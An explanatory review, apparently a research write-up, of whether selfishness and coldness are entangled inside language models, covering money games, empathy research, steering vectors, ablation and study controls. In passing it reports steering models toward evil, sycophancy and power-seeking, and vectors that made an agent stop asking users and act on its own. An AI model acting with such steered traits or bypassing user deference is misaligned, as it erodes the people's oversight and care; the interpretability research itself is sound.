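# Are economic preferences and social attitudes entangled inside language models?

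## Money games, empathy and the inside of a language model

Economists infer what an agent wants from what it chooses. Its economic preferences are the trade-offs it makes between its own payoff, other people's payoffs, risk and delay. Social preferences are the economic preferences that concern other people's payoffs, such as altruism and dislike of inequality. Psychologists more often study social attitudes, which are stances toward other people such as empathy, callousness, trust and moral approval. They infer these attitudes from what people say or how they judge a case.

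Researchers now apply both sets of tools to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. They have models split sums of money with imaginary partners and fill in empathy questionnaires. They can also change the numbers inside a model directly, which they can't do with a human subject. Either this or further training can make a model more generous or more selfish, warmer or colder.

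Suppose a company uses a language model as a purchasing agent. The agent gives too much away in negotiations, so the company's engineers adjust it to care more about its own side's payoff, and it starts getting better prices. The adjustment might also make it colder toward people, so that it brushes off a supplier's account of a failed harvest or judges a dishonest trick more leniently than before. If so, self-interest and coldness are entangled, meaning that they overlap in the model and that reading or changing one also reads or changes the other. The new coldness is spillover, a change in a trait that nobody targeted. The reverse can also happen if engineers make a customer-service model more empathetic and it then hands out refunds it shouldn't.

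There is only weak evidence that selfish people are also cold, and language models need not resemble people in this respect. Most of the experiments on models date from 2025 and 2026 and used open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, with 7 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The results conflict, and interpreting them requires some background on the money games, empathy, and how researchers change a model's internals.

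### Four games for money

In the Dictator Game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. Dictators get nothing back for what they give, yet people in this role give away about 28% on average, according to Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 616 experiments. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) cite that figure in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, alongside an average of 30.6% from their own collection. Individual choices cluster at a few amounts. Across the 41 studies for which they had the full distribution, 34.7% of dictators gave nothing, 25.9% gave half and 8.5% gave everything.

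The game is useful because the recipient can't respond, so the dictator's choice doesn't depend on a guess about what the other player will do. This makes it a fairly clean measure of how someone weighs their own money against a stranger's, but it doesn't show why they give. A dictator who gives away $50 out of $100 could equally care about the recipient, dislike being ahead, or want to look fair.

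Giving in the dictator game also depends on the available options and the wording. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews an experiment by the economist John List in which dictators had $10 and recipients $5. About 70% of dictators gave something, most often $2.50. List then added the option of taking a dollar from the recipient. Only 20% chose this option, but the peak at $2.50 disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice. Changing the wording alone can also affect giving. The paper describes experiments in which dictators chose between giving everything and giving nothing, and only the verb in the instructions changed. About 5% chose the altruistic option when the instructions spoke of "boosting" the recipient, compared with 29% when the selfish option was to "steal". This should worry anyone who tests language models,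 because a model receives the game only as text.

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so a generous offer can come from generosity or from fear of rejection. Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2014) point out in *In Others' Shoes* that many thoroughly selfish proposers make fair-looking offers because these maximise what they expect to earn. Comparing the same player's offers in the two games helps separate these motives, since only the Ultimatum offer is partly strategic. A responder who turns down $10 because the proposer kept $90 can't be acting out of greed. The rejection points to a dislike of being behind or a wish to punish, but the game alone can't distinguish these motives.

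The Trust Game adds risk. A trustor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it (say by three), and the trustee returns as much or as little as they like. If the trustor sends $10, the trustee receives $30 and may return $15 or nothing. A large transfer can reflect faith in the trustee, willingness to take risks, or generosity. Beliefs appear to matter a good deal. Popov (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, used data on 2,479 people playing six games and found that beliefs about other people's prosociality predicted behaviour in both of the games where a player depends on someone else under uncertainty. The amount the trustee returns is a cleaner measure of social preferences, but it still mixes altruism with reciprocity (repaying a kindness).

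In the Public Goods Game, all players decide at the same time how much to put into a common pot. Suppose four players have $20 each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. Each dollar a player contributes returns 50 cents to that player and 50 cents to each of the others. If everyone contributes everything, each leaves with $40. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything leaves with $50. Contributions therefore reflect both concern for the group and expectations about what the others will do. A person who expects to be the only contributor may hold back without being selfish.

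### Putting a number on the dislike of inequality

To compare players, or models, it helps to turn choices into parameters. The best-known way of doing this for social preferences is a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For two players it reads:

U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

Here "own" and "other" are the two payoffs. The first penalty, weighted by α, applies when a player has less than the other and represents the discomfort of being behind. The second, weighted by β, applies when the player has more and represents the discomfort of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α, so people mind being ahead no more than being behind. A purely selfish agent has α = β = 0.

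Take a Dictator Game with $100, and let g be the gift. The dictator keeps 100 − g. As long as g is below 50 the dictator is ahead, by 100 − 2g, and only the β term matters:

U = (100 − g) − β × (100 − 2g) = 100 × (1 − β) + (2β − 1) × g

Up to the equal split, each extra dollar given therefore changes utility by 2β − 1, because it costs the dictator one dollar but shrinks the gap by two. The dictator gives $50 if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. With β = 0.6, keeping everything yields a utility of 40 and splitting equally yields 50. With β = 0.3, keeping everything yields 70 and splitting equally still yields 50. Past the equal split, each further dollar lowers utility by 1 + 2α, so nobody should give more than half.

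The parameter α doesn't affect the dictator's choice between giving nothing and giving half, but it does affect which offers a responder accepts in the Ultimatum Game. A responder offered s dollars out of 100, where s is below 50, gets a utility of s − α × (100 − 2s) from accepting and zero from rejecting, so they accept only if s is at least 100α / (1 + 2α). A responder with α = 0.5 rejects anything under $25, and one with α = 1 rejects anything under about $33.

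The formula also shows why the Public Goods Game is hard to interpret. The same preferences can produce full cooperation or none, depending on what a player expects the others to do. With several players, the formula averages each penalty over the others. Take the four-player game above and suppose the other three contribute everything. Holding back one dollar earns a player 50 cents but puts that player a dollar ahead of each of the others, which carries a penalty of β, so anyone with β above 0.5 contributes. If the other three contribute nothing, contributing a dollar loses 50 cents and puts the player a dollar behind everyone else, and no value of β makes that worthwhile.

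The model describes people only roughly. It predicts the two big peaks in dictator giving, at nothing and at half. But nearly 40% of the dictators in the sample that Capraro and colleagues assembled give some other amount, and the model can't account for the 8.5% who give everything. Other formulas fit some experiments better. Capraro and colleagues report that in a series of dictator experiments Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin ran in 2002, narrow self-interest was consistent with 68% of the data, inequality aversion with 75%, and a preference for raising everyone's total payoff with 97%. Fehr and Schmidt's version is still the standard, probably because its two numbers are easy to estimate and compare, and researchers have fitted them to language models too.

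### Empathy, and why it is not altruism

Empathy covers at least two abilities, and a person can have one without the other. In *The influence of role awareness, empathy induction and trait empathy*, Herne, Hietanen and colleagues (2022) define cognitive empathy as the capacity to understand what others feel, and affective empathy as the capacity to feel it along with them. They distinguish both from empathic concern, which is feeling *for* someone rather than feeling *as* they do. In a broader sense, "affective empathy" includes both sharing another person's feelings and caring about them. Under either definition, it differs from cognitive empathy. A good con artist, for example, understands what people feel but doesn't care what happens to them.

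Altruism, by contrast, is behavior. Herne and colleagues use the term to mean giving resources to others at a cost to oneself and without expecting anything back, whatever the motive. A person can donate out of habit or principle while feeling very little, or be so upset by another person's suffering that they leave the room instead of helping.

Cognitive empathy is an especially unreliable sign of kindness, because knowing what others feel and expect is useful to selfish people too. Artinger and colleagues tested 116 students in Germany and found that differences in empathy did not affect their behavior in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games. Skill at understanding others served self-interest or prosocial goals, depending on what the person wanted. Cognitive empathy would likewise remain useful to the purchasing agent in the opening example after it lost its concern for suppliers. If the agent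 kept that skill, a questionnaire that mixed the two kinds of empathy could rate it nearly as empathetic as before, or fail to show which kind had changed.

### How these traits go together in people

Testing whether generosity and warmth are more closely correlated in a model than in people requires a human benchmark. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) provides a good one for economic preferences. It reports a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, with samples covering about 90% of the world's population. The survey measured risk-taking by asking people to choose between a sure payment and a coin flip for a larger one, and patience by asking them to choose between money today and more money in a year. It measured altruism by people's willingness to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate, and trust by their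 agreement that people have only the best intentions. It also measured positive reciprocity, the readiness to return favours, and negative reciprocity, the readiness to punish unfair treatment. The table gives the correlations between these preferences across individuals, after removing differences between countries.

| | Patience | Risk-taking | Positive reciprocity | Negative reciprocity | Altruism |
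|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 0.21 | | | | |
| Positive reciprocity | 0.08 | 0.07 | | | |
| Negative reciprocity | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.01 | | |
| Altruism | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.07 | |
| Trust | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

These correlations are all positive, and most are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two traits have in common, which is about 2% for altruism and trust and about 1% for altruism and either risk-taking or patience. Someone's generosity therefore barely predicts how they will handle a gamble. The only sizeable correlation is between altruism and returning favours, at 0.33, or 11% of shared variation.

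Survey answers are noisy, and noise weakens correlations, so the true links are probably stronger. Earlier work that Falk and colleagues cite found a correlation of about 0.6 between people's first and second answers to individual risk questions. If the altruism and trust measures were both that unreliable, the observed 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.25, which is still modest. There is also some doubt about how well the survey predicts behaviour. Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) repeated the exercise with students in Tehran and got mixed results, with the strongest for altruism. Questions that described a hypothetical version of a game predicted play in the real one, but general self-descriptions mostly did not.

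The correlations also depend on whether one compares people or countries. Across country averages, altruism and positive reciprocity correlate at 0.71, more than twice the figure for individuals, while altruism is unrelated to risk-taking or patience. Comparing twenty language models is more like comparing countries than comparing people, at least if each model's score is an average over many answers.

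Even within social preferences, people are not very consistent. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, note that people's behaviour correlates at 0.70 to 0.80 when they play the same game twice, but at only about 0.40 between different games. In a large 2018 experiment by Chapman and colleagues, which Capraro and colleagues discuss, eight standard measures of prosociality fell into three virtually unrelated clusters (altruism, punishment and dislike of inequality). This fits poorly with Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which ties both giving and rejecting to a single dislike of unequal payoffs. It is also a reason not to treat any one game as the measure of a model's selfishness.

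The survey by Falk and colleagues did not measure empathy, so evidence for a link between warmth and giving has to come from smaller laboratory studies, whose results conflict. Herne and colleagues gave 131 dictators in Finland 16 euros each and compared their gifts with their scores on two empathy questionnaires. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.14, and none was statistically significant. Empathic concern had the strongest correlation, while the correlations for cognitive empathy were 0.07 on one questionnaire and 0.12 on the other. In a regression that accounted for the experimental conditions, affective empathy did predict larger gifts among people who knew for certain that they were the dictator. Herne and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Edele and colleagues that found a much stronger correlation, 0.53 for affective empathy, and several others that found no link.

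Other tasks show a clearer link with empathy. In *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, participants watched a dictator treat someone unfairly and could then pay to help the victim. Those with more empathic concern paid more, with a correlation of 0.24. In a separate game where they could pay to punish the dictator, the correlation was zero. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* also links prosocial choices in two tasks to higher empathic concern and lower emotional apathy. Empathy seems to matter more when people can see a victim. The standard Dictator Game has only an anonymous stranger with less money, and a fair split there may reflect politeness more than empathy. *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* cites several studies linking fair dictator splits to politeness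 and to honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity and fair dealing.

A reasonable summary is that caring about others has a correlation of 0.1 to 0.25 with costly giving, and merely understanding them has a correlation close to zero. For comparison, Thielmann and colleagues pooled 770 studies covering 51 personality traits and found average correlations with behaviour in the games of −0.18 to 0.26, so no trait came close to determining what people did.

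All of this describes differences between people, whereas a researcher who makes a model more empathetic and then watches how it splits money is changing one trait within a single subject. The nearest human equivalent is an experiment that induces empathy. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019), in *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, did this with 474 dictators, who could split 10 euros either 8 to 2 in their own favour or equally. A perspective-taking exercise made the dictators feel more empathy for the recipient but did not change how they split the money, even though the study was large enough to detect a typical effect in social psychology almost every time. Herne and colleagues had dictators write down what the recipient would feel. Average gifts rose from 6.19 to 7.21 euros, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). So in people, increasing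 empathy raises giving a little or not at all. The manipulations were mild, though, and nobody can increase a person's empathy the way they can a model's.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries at each of 32 layers. If the text is "I'll keep all of it", the activations at the last word contain the information the model has computed about the sentence so far, presumably including that someone is declining to share.

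Single entries rarely mean much, so researchers look for directions. A direction is a line through the space of possible activations along which some trait varies, and it is written as another list of 4,096 numbers. To measure the trait, researchers multiply the activations by the direction entry by entry and add up the products. A direction for selfishness should give a higher total for "I'll keep all of it" than for "let's split it".

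The usual way to find such a direction is to subtract averages. Researchers collect responses that show a trait and responses that don't, average the activations in each set, and take the difference:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version for character traits. Given a trait's name and description, the pipeline writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, then computes the difference, which is called a persona vector. The researchers concentrated on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and the tendency to make up facts, and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The method has a weakness for studying entanglement, because the difference picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets of responses. If the selfish examples are also rude, the "selfishness" vector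 will contain some rudeness, and the two traits will look entangled because of how the prompts were written.

A direction becomes a steering vector when researchers add it to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + α × v

Here h is the original list of activations, h' is the altered one, and α (unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's α) sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes away from the trait. Researchers use steering to test whether a direction influences a trait, since it can track the trait without affecting it. When Anthropic steered two small open-weight models with the evil vector, the models began to talk about unethical acts. When Anthropic trained models on data that made them behave worse and then steered against the bad traits, the traits weakened, but the models also became less capable in general. So if a heavily steered model starts to split money strangely, it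 may have become more generous, or it may just be making mistakes.

A toy model with two numbers instead of 4,096 can show what entanglement would look like. Suppose selfish responses average (4, 0) and generous ones (1, 4), so the difference is v = (3, −4). Steering toward selfishness with α = 0.5 changes a sentence's activations from (2, 3) to (3.5, 1). If the model's warmth is the second number, it drops from 3 to 1 as an unintended side effect. If the model instead stores warmth along the direction (0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to v, warmth is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4 before steering and 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 after, so it doesn't change. But a right angle at one layer doesn't prove that two traits are independent, because a real model passes the altered activations through many further layers, where the traits can still affect each other.

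Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers study this overlap without naming a trait first. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of components called features. It has many thousands of features but can use only a few for any one token, and this constraint tends to produce features with a recognisable meaning. On "I'll keep all of it", the active features might be one for first-person statements, one for possession and one for refusing to share. Researchers label the features afterwards by checking which texts activate them. Each feature has its own direction, so researchers can also use it to steer the model. A selfishness vector and a coldness vector may overlap because both contain the same feature, such as one for contempt. A researcher who finds that feature could try removing it while leaving the rest of the selfishness vector in place.

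## How to test whether two traits are entangled

Researchers who report that a model's selfishness and coldness are entangled may mean that the directions representing the two traits overlap inside the model, that steering the model toward selfishness also makes it behave more coldly, or that training it on selfish examples makes it behave more coldly. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false, though they are easy to confuse.

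Overlap between directions, spillover from steering and spillover from training each need a separate measure. Even if two traits' directions overlap, steering one trait may not affect the other, because later layers can be insensitive to the part of the push that the directions share. Steering can also spill over between directions at right angles. For example, a model steered to keep all the money may then write a curt explanation that fits that choice. Training may have different effects from steering, because it changes the weights in many layers at once and needn't follow any direction that a researcher has extracted.

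### Overlap between directions

The usual measure of geometric overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (|u| × |w|)

Here u · w is calculated like a trait reading, with w in place of the activations, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

A cosine of 0.2 between the directions for selfishness and coldness could arise by chance, even in a space of 4,096 dimensions, because a model's activations don't vary evenly across that space. Two random directions in the full space have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time. But in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) estimated that activations in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B vary noticeably along only 59 dimensions. Unrelated directions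 confined to 59 dimensions would typically have a cosine of around 0.13, positive or negative, so 0.2 would be unremarkable.

The cosine also depends on how researchers find the directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted directions for five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, in two ways from the same prompts. They used the usual difference of averages and the direction along which the activations varied most. The two directions for a single trait had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet steering with either gave similar trait scores. The study did not compare either steered version with the unsteered model, so the scores may be similar partly because neither direction had much effect. Even so, if two directions for politeness can differ this much, one cosine between politeness and generosity is weak evidence about whether the traits are entangled.

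It is sensible to extract each direction several times from different prompts, because noise can make two traits look more distinct than they are. If repeats of the selfishness direction have a cosine of only 0.6 with each other, and so do repeats of the coldness direction, then a cosine of 0.5 between the two traits is nearly what we would expect if they were the same trait. Noisy survey answers cause the same problem in studies of people.

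Researchers can also measure overlap by running many texts through the model, computing each text's position along both directions (its projections), and correlating the two sets of projections. The result can differ from the cosine. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but if three texts have the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), their projections correlate perfectly. The correlation therefore depends heavily on the choice of texts. In ordinary writing, selfish acts and cold words tend to occur together, and a correlation may reflect only that.

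*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) uses texts in which moral and economic value vary independently. It pairs each of 17 actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral, with a background object at four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. A similar test for generosity and warmth would include an affectionate note from someone who keeps all $100 and a curt one from someone who gives away $50.

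Cosines and correlations are symmetric, so neither can show that one trait influences another but not the reverse. In several of the models that Cho and colleagues tested, for example, the morality of an action distorted price ratings, but the price did not affect moral ratings.

### Steering one trait and measuring the other

To test for spillover from steering, researchers add the selfishness vector and compare the model's coldness with and without it. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, summarise such comparisons with an entanglement ratio:

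E = |unintended shift| / |intended shift|

E is 0 if the other trait doesn't move, and 1 or more if it moves at least as far as the target. If steering toward selfishness raises the amount a model keeps by 0.8 standard deviations and its coldness by 0.2, E is 0.25. Steering toward coldness might raise coldness by 0.8 and the amount kept by 0.6, for an E of 0.75. Because E can differ depending on which trait is steered, a study should report it for both directions.

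The ratio has some weaknesses. It requires a common scale, and standard deviations are the obvious choice, because dollars kept and points on an empathy questionnaire aren't comparable. It drops the sign, so a model that becomes warmer gets the same E as one that becomes colder by the same amount. It is also unreliable when the target trait barely changes. If the intended shift is 0.05, a random change of 0.1 in the other trait gives an E of 2.

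We can predict E from the cosine between the two trait directions. For example, if the selfishness direction is u = (1, 0) and the coldness direction is w = (0.5, 0.866), both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.5. Pushing the activations by 4 along u adds (4, 0) to them, which raises the selfishness reading by 4 and the coldness reading by 4 × 0.5 = 2. If behaviour followed the readings, E would be 0.5.

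To prevent this, researchers can project w out of u, which means subtracting the part of u that lies along w:

u − 0.5 × w = (1, 0) − (0.25, 0.433) = (0.75, −0.433)

The result has a length of 0.866, so dividing it by 0.866 restores a length of 1 and gives the direction (0.866, −0.5). A push of 4 along this direction changes the activations by (3.46, −2). The selfishness reading now rises by 3.46, and the coldness reading changes by 3.46 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.866 = 0.

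This removes 13% of the intended effect. In general, if the original cosine is c, the same push keeps a share √(1 − c²) of its effect, so the loss grows quickly for traits that overlap a lot. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found a cosine of 0.87 between the directions for power-seeking and for coordinating with other AIs. At that cosine, the push would keep only about half its effect. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that forcing the directions for the Big Five (the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality) to be strictly at right angles substantially weakened steering's effect on behaviour.

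All these numbers are measured at one layer and may not predict the model's behaviour. Later layers can mix the traits again, and the extracted direction may not capture every way the model can become colder. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered a model away from sycophancy, its warmth score fell from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering it toward warmth as well raised the score to only 30. The score reached 43 with a method that gives each trait its own coordinate, so geometry explained some but not all of the interference.

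There is also evidence that steering one trait can affect another even when their vectors barely overlap. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits of AI agents, including autonomy, eagerness to use tools, and deference. No two vectors had a cosine above 0.086. Yet the vectors for these three traits all made the model ask the user for help less often and act on its own more. This evidence isn't conclusive, because most of the vectors belong to different layers, and cosines between vectors from different layers are hard to interpret.

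Steering tests what a direction can do when someone pushes along it. Directional ablation tests whether the model normally relies on it. If u has length 1, ablation replaces the activations h with

h' = h − (h · u) × u

Subtracting the model's reading along the selfishness direction u turns a reading of 3 into 0 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. If the model then responds differently to a supplier's account of a failed harvest, its response depended on the selfishness direction. Cho and colleagues got no reliable effects this way, so they subtracted twice as much, which turns a reading of 3 into −3. This "double ablation" changed the models' answers, but it is weaker evidence that the models rely on the direction, because flipping a reading is itself a kind of steering.

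### Training on one trait and measuring the rest

For training, the natural measure is a table that shows how increasing each trait changes all the others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, made such a spillover matrix for 24 traits, among them cooperation, agreeableness and risk-taking. Each row is the trait they increased, and each column is a trait they measured afterwards. A cell contains

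S(A → B) = score on B after increasing A − score on B before

The diagonal, where A and B are the same trait, shows whether the training worked. The other cells show spillover.

Another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues convert a score s into log(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101, then average over the test questions and divide by the spread of the individual results. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale. Without it, a trait that started near 100 would hardly seem to change. Before the division, a move from 90 to 99 counts for 2.04, almost as much as the 2.15 for a move from 50 to 90.

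The matrix depends on the training method as well as the model. Spillover from imitating example answers correlated at only 0.42 with spillover from reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that the judge rates highly. So a link between selfishness and coldness under one method may not appear under the other.

The activations did not match the behaviour either. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues measured how training on each of 24 traits shifted a small Qwen model's activations. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, even for traits they expected to be opposites, largely because every kind of training moved the activations in one shared direction. After they removed that shared part, the shifts for supposed opposites pointed no further apart than those for random pairs.

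### Reading a trait is not controlling it

Steering along a direction that only tracks a trait doesn't change the trait itself. For example, a model might represent that a text describes a selfish person but not use that information when it splits money itself.

In Yap's experiment, the directions for tool use and risk-taking came from the same layer, and each accounted for about 79% of the difference between prompts written to bring out the trait and prompts written to suppress it. Steering with the tool-use vector made the model use more tools, but steering with the risk vector mostly made it stop asking for help, without doing anything else instead. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar gap between detecting and steering the Big Five traits. The directions were useful for detecting personality, but how well they changed it depended strongly on context,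 and explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode them.

A failed steering attempt doesn't prove that a direction is irrelevant. Yap's autonomy vector had a large effect when it was present throughout, but no detectable effect when Yap added it only while the model wrote its answer. Processing the prompt had apparently already determined whether the model would ask or act.

Erasing a trait from the activations raises the same difficulty. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, applied a dedicated erasure method to seven traits in three small models. After the erasure, a newly trained linear classifier could detect the traits with 66% accuracy, down from 89%, where guessing would give 50%. But they generated no text after the erasure, so we don't know whether it would have changed the models' behavior.

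### Overlap that comes from the prompts

Using the words "selfish" and "generous" in the prompts can make a selfishness vector also encode coldness, just as rude examples can make it encode rudeness. "Selfish" is an insult and "generous" is a compliment, so a model playing a selfish person may add contempt that has nothing to do with payoffs.

Suppose a model stores concern for its own payoff in one number and coldness in another, and the two are not connected. If the "selfish" prompts raise the first number by 4 and the second by 3, the difference of averages is (4, 3). This vector has a length of 5 and a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6 with the coldness direction, so steering with it will make the model colder.

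Something like this probably happened with warmth and sycophancy. Ogasawara and colleagues believe that some examples they designed to capture only one trait showed both, and hardly any examples were warm without being sycophantic. Hunter and colleagues were more careful, scoring every reference answer on all the other traits and replacing questions that brought out several at once. They still concluded that their training data never isolated a single trait.

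In money games, researchers can partly fix this by stating the split in dollars and avoiding the adjectives. They can also balance the examples so that half the messages from people who keep the money are warm and half are cold, and likewise for people who share it. In the toy model, the second number would then average out to zero, leaving (4, 0).

### Controls for a sound study

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction disrupts it. Researchers should therefore also steer with random vectors of the same length, and count an effect as spillover only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of the random vectors. Yap compared the steered runs with unsteered ones, which can't rule out a general disruption. Even the vector for deference made the model defer to the user less, so some of the effect common to the five vectors may have come from the strength of the steering.

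Training experiments need an equivalent control. Hunter and colleagues trained copies of each model on data designed not to bring out any particular trait, and their Qwen3.5-9B still became somewhat less caring toward the user. It also became less caring, on average, when they trained it on other traits. A researcher who had trained this model only on selfish answers could easily have mistaken the change for evidence of a link between selfishness and coldness.

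If an intervention has several parts, a comparison with the untouched model can't show which part caused the effect. Razdan and Balamurugan tested a steering method that combines a learned filter with a simpler shift and rescaling of the activations. Removing only the filter made no consistent difference to the trait scores, though it changed the wording of most responses.

Tests that use money games also need unrelated numerical tasks as controls, because the model answers with a number. A vector that makes a model prefer small numbers will look like a selfishness vector if the model has to say how much money it would give. Cho and colleagues had their models rate the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather, and ablating the value directions did not affect these ratings. For a Dictator Game, simple arithmetic about dividing $100 would be closer to the task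 being tested.

Coherence checks matter because a confused model can score as if its traits had changed. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that when researchers simply added personality vectors together, perplexity rose sharply before personality shifted much. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it is high for garbled writing. Dang and colleagues checked perplexity and also gave their steered models general exam questions, on which accuracy fell from 61% to 53% in the worst case.

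Yap's measure of autonomy shows how such damage can be mistaken for a trait. It counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user for help, even if the model had stopped using tools altogether. At the best setting for the risk vector, the model stopped using tools in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. The risk vector's large apparent effect on autonomy may therefore be mostly breakdown. Similarly, recording unreadable answers in the Dictator Game as gifts of zero would make heavily steered models look selfish.

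Floor and ceiling effects can hide spillover. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered toward warmth, sycophancy barely changed, from 85.0 to 84.5. The two traits could still be entangled, because sycophancy had little room to rise and warmth itself rose by only 4.5 points. Self-interest may be especially hard to test because *PERSONA* (2026) reports strong resistance to steering toward "self-interested", even with large pushes. If steering doesn't make a model more selfish, the test can't show whether selfishness brings coldness with it. Hunter and colleagues excluded the 24 of 240 runs that had failed to move their own target enough. Choosing games in which the unsteered model gives a middling amount, and pushing in both directions, also helps.

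Finally, the judge shouldn't use the same trait description that produced the vector. If a description of generosity mentions kindness, the prompts will contain kindness and the judge will reward it, scoring a warmer tone as more generous. Razdan and Balamurugan had a related problem. Their coherence rubric gave top marks only to answers without made-up facts, but making up facts was one of the traits they were steering, so they had to rescore 960 responses. Venkatesh and Kurapath used ready-made classifiers instead of custom rubrics. In money games, researchers can record the sum directly and need a judge only for warmth.

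Even a separate judge may not give a reliable answer. Razdan and Balamurugan had a second judge model score some of the same responses, and its trait scores correlated at 0.89 with the first judge's. But on five pairs of responses from one small model, the filter raised the first judge's sycophancy scores by 18 points and lowered the second's by 10.

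## Whether selfish and generous are two ends of one scale

A model might represent selfishness and generosity on one scale, from keeping everything to giving everything away, or it might represent them separately. An engineer who wanted a tougher purchasing agent could subtract a generosity vector if there were only one scale. If selfishness were represented separately, subtracting that vector would make the agent indifferent to the supplier without making it pursue its own payoff.

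Experiments from 2026 on two small models seem to conflict. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector could make the model either more or less generous. On Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B, pushing toward altruism more than tripled giving, while pushing away from it reduced giving only slightly and eventually raised it.

### Changing one word

The Llama experiment comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They had the model play a Dictator Game with $100 and told it that it was either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". The two prompts were otherwise identical, and the model had to answer with only a whole number. The researchers took the ten most likely next tokens, dropped any that weren't numbers from 0 to 100, and averaged the rest, weighted by probability, instead of sampling many answers. With neither adjective,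 the model gave away 46.4% of the money. It gave 49.1% as a generous decision maker and 22.1% as a selfish one. The selfish figure is not far below the human average of 28%.

They then looked for the SAE features behind this difference. At each layer, they subtracted the activations at the last token of the selfish prompt from those at the last token of the generous prompt. If δ is the result and d is a feature's direction (with length 1), the feature's attribution score is

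A = δ · d

In the earlier toy model, generous responses averaged (1, 4) and selfish ones (4, 0), so δ = (−3, 4). A feature with the direction (0, 1) scores 4 and points toward generosity. A feature with the direction (1, 0) scores −3 and points toward selfishness. A feature with the direction (0.8, 0.6) scores −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so it contributes nothing to the difference.

A feature might score highly on one pair of prompts because of an accident of wording, such as the number 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation on eight more pairs. Three changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, three swapped in the adjectives "prosocial" or "egoistic", and two reworded the task. They kept only features that were active in all nine pairs and whose scores always had the same sign. Of these, they selected the 2,048 with the largest average scores, ignoring the sign, which is 0.024% of the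 roughly 8.4 million features across the model's 32 layers.

They used activation patching to test whether these features affect giving. This means running the model on one prompt while replacing some of its activations with those from another. They left the word "generous" in the prompt but set the 2,048 features to the values they had under "selfish". Giving fell by 18.6 points, from 49.1% to 30.5%. The selfish prompt itself produced 22.1%, so this tiny share of the features accounts for about 69% of the difference between the two prompts.

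The researchers also sorted the features by the kind of question that activates them, using psychology's terms for quick intuition ("System 1") and slow deliberation ("System 2"). They labelled a feature System 1 if it was more active on questions such as whether a film review is positive, and System 2 if it was more active on multi-step problems such as school arithmetic. Patching the 328 System 2 features lowered giving by 10.3 points. Patching the 327 System 1 features lowered it by only 1.0, close to the 0.5 from patching the same number of randomly chosen unlabelled features. Patching both groups together lowered giving by 18.8 points, well above the sum of the separate effects, so the System 1 features seem to matter when the System 2 features change with them.

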